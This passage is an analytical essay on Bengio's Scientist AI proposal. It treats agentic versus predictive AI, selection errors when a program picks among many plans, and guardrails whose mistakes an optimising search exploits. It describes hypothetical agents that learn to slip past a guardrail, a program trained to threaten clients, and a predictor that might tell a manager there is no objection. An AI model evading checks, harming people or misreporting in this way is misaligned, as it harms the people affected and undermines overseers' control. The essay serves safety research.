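Gwern was right about the demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies make their models agentic because users want it. The evidence on whether agents are more intelligent is more mixed. Models get most of their knowledge of the world from predicting fixed data, and Bengio says this kind of training works better than reinforcement learning. Gwern also calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.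 Language models became worse at predicting text after developers trained them to act, so an agent does not automatically keep all of a tool's abilities. But Gwern would count choosing what to think about, which models learn in reasoning training, as a kind of action. LawZero's Explainer also makes such choices, so LawZero has already accepted part of Gwern's argument in its design.

### When the best-looking plan is a mistake

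A predictor that reports its best estimates can still mislead the program that queries it, because the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

Suppose the program compares 1,000 plans, each with a real 50% chance of success. The predictor's estimates are right on average, and none is deliberately distorted, but they have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The plan with the highest estimate will therefore appear, on average, to have about an 82% chance of success (50 + 3.24 × 10), although its real chance is still 50%.

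| Plans compared | Apparent chance of the best-looking plan | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 50% |

Programs can face this many plans. Choosing one of three actions each day for a week gives 3⁷, or 2,187, possible plans. The errors can also make the program miss a plan that really is better. If one of the 1,000 has a true chance of 70%, the program will pick it only about 12% of the time, because at least one of the other 999 usually looks better.

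A predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly would not have this problem. If the data implied that the plans were equally good, it would give them all 50%. If it gave a plan 82%, it would already have accounted for the possibility that this estimate was too optimistic. But a real network only approximates the posterior, and a program that takes the highest number tends to choose plans that the network overestimates. Querying the same network again does not help if it repeats its mistake. A second predictor with independent errors would help, since its estimate for the chosen plan would average 50%.

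The same thing happens with estimates of harm, where the mistakes can be much worse. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 plans are harmful and, like the false threat, work better than any harmless one. Suppose also that the guardrail wrongly passes each harmful plan with a probability of 0.01, independently of the others. If the program submits one plan at random, the chance that it does something harmful is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. If it instead carries out the most effective plan that the same guardrail allows, it does something harmful whenever the guardrail has missed at least one of the 100. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

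This can happen even if the program has no information that a guardrail exists. Training a policy against the guardrail could make the problem worse, because the policy might learn from past refusals to find actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. Bengio compares this with jailbreaks, in which people search for wording that gets past a model's safety training.

### The agentic Scientist AI

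Bengio told Wiblin that a fully adversarial contest is hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect and a clever enough opponent will find its mistakes. He proposes that developers train both sides. In an agentic Scientist AI, one network would answer questions about which action to take and how likely an action is to cause harm. Training would hold the policy back wherever the harm estimate is uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, so the system could reject a plan when the risk was uncertain.

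Avoiding uncertain plans helps only if the network can identify which of its estimates are bad. The 1,000 equally good plans all have the same typical error, so subtracting a safety margin lowers every estimate equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose instead that 900 plans are familiar, with typical errors of 2 points, and 100 are unusual, with typical errors of 15. The true chance is still 50% for each.

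| Margin subtracted | Best-looking familiar plan | Best-looking unusual plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 88% |
| Twice the typical error | 52% | 58% |
| Three times the typical error | 50% | 43% |

With the smaller margin, the program still chooses an unusual plan on these averages, and only the larger margin changes its choice. If it compared a greater number of unusual plans, it would need an even larger margin. The network's uncertainty estimates might also be wrong, and a search for plans that look good would tend to find those errors too. Bengio says his mathematical guarantees do not depend on the uncertainty estimates, which would only improve the chances.

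He has in mind a guarantee that the agent would have an exponentially small probability of achieving any "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a network with random parameters could achieve only by incredible luck. He told Wiblin that the mathematics for the Predictor can be reused, with modified training. It is not obvious how, because a useful policy has to favour some actions for their effects, which seems to conflict with consequence-invariance now that both would be in the same network.

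One possible solution is to treat the policy as another prediction. Bengio said the system could use records of what any agent did and what happened next to learn "conditional probabilities of what actions to do" to achieve particular goals. In the office example, that could mean asking which action the program took, given that the client paid and nobody was seriously harmed. If the three actions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.26 for the reminder, 0.43 for the phone call and 0.31 for the threat.

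A program that picked actions at random with these probabilities would be much less prone to selection errors. If it chose among the 1,000 equally good plans this way, its chosen plan would appear to have a 52% chance on average instead of 82%. But it would threaten nearly a third of clients unless a guardrail stopped it, and it would often pass over the best plan. A program that always took the most probable action would avoid the threats, but it would again be prone to selection errors.

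No paper on the agentic version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The July paper by Bengio and colleagues covers only the Predictor and lists safety cases for agents built on it as future work. LawZero's *Research* page did not list an agentic paper in late November, but this is weak evidence because the page did not list the July paper either. In April, Bengio said the agentic version was the most ambitious part of the programme and might take "more years than months".

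*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes a plan risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time. It also proves that the agent's own plans will not cause any given simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. For example, if no mentor ever deletes the client database, the agent should not delete it either. These proofs are for an idealised agent that considers every possible program, and the paper leaves versions a computer could run to future work. The results support the general idea of avoiding uncertain plans, but not Bengio's method.

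In experiments with existing models, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions a larger role in an agent's decisions did not steadily make it safer. Letting predictions constrain the agent's actions could help, but the benefit varied between models and environments. These constraints could also reduce the number of tasks the agent completed, and they required much more computing power. None of the predictors were trained with LawZero's method, so the results do not refute its proposal, but they show that adding a predictor is not enough to make an agent safe.

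Others doubt that the agent would be competitive. Wiblin pointed out that a year or two earlier, models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and companies had to put a lot of extra training into teaching them to act. Bengio answered that the predictor could learn from recorded actions and their consequences, and that better causal reasoning might even make it more capable. One listener doubted that a system trained only to predict could match agents trained directly by reinforcement learning, and imagined two armies, one with an AI that answers questions about where to aim and one with an AI that simply fires. Bengio expects a full-scale agent to need about as much computing power as the leading models, which is more than LawZero can afford.

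### Is a goal in the code safer?

If anyone can add the loop, the predictor's lack of goals may seem of little use, because a more accurate predictor would make a more effective agent for whoever controls the code. Bengio accepts that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself", and that this would be as dangerous as an AI that escaped control by accident. He says preventing this will take international agreements as well as technical work.

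On the opposite view, the location of the goal still matters. LawZero distinguishes explicit agency, in which people have wrapped a system in a loop, from implicit agency, which nobody specified. In the office program, a line of code sets the goal of getting the client to pay. The manager can read that line, and can change the program's next choice by deleting it or adding a limit on harm. In the model that learned through reinforcement learning to threaten clients, the tendency is spread across the network's parameters, and the office might discover it only when a client complains.

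An honest predictor can also help check the plan. Before acting, the program can ask it whether the manager would object if they knew all about the plan. Although the predictor's earlier answers led the program to choose the plan, an honest predictor has no reason to protect it, whereas one with its own interest in the payment might say the manager wouldn't object. *AI Safety* describes a similar arrangement in which an agentic program proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty before the program goes ahead.

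The second view seems stronger if the worry is that an AI will develop hidden goals, and the first if the worry is misuse or competition. But people can read a goal without knowing what it will lead to. The line about payment, for example, does not cover threats. The guardrail's definition of harm has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say theirs does not have to be perfect, because in their design it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. But a program that searches thousands of plans for the most effective one the guardrail will allow puts the definition under that pressure.

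The advantage also depends on keeping the program simple. The office's program has three actions and one goal, so a manager can check it in a minute. A more useful program might have a language model suggest the actions, divide the goal into smaller ones and rewrite the questions for the predictor. The manager could then read all the code and still have little idea what the program would do next.
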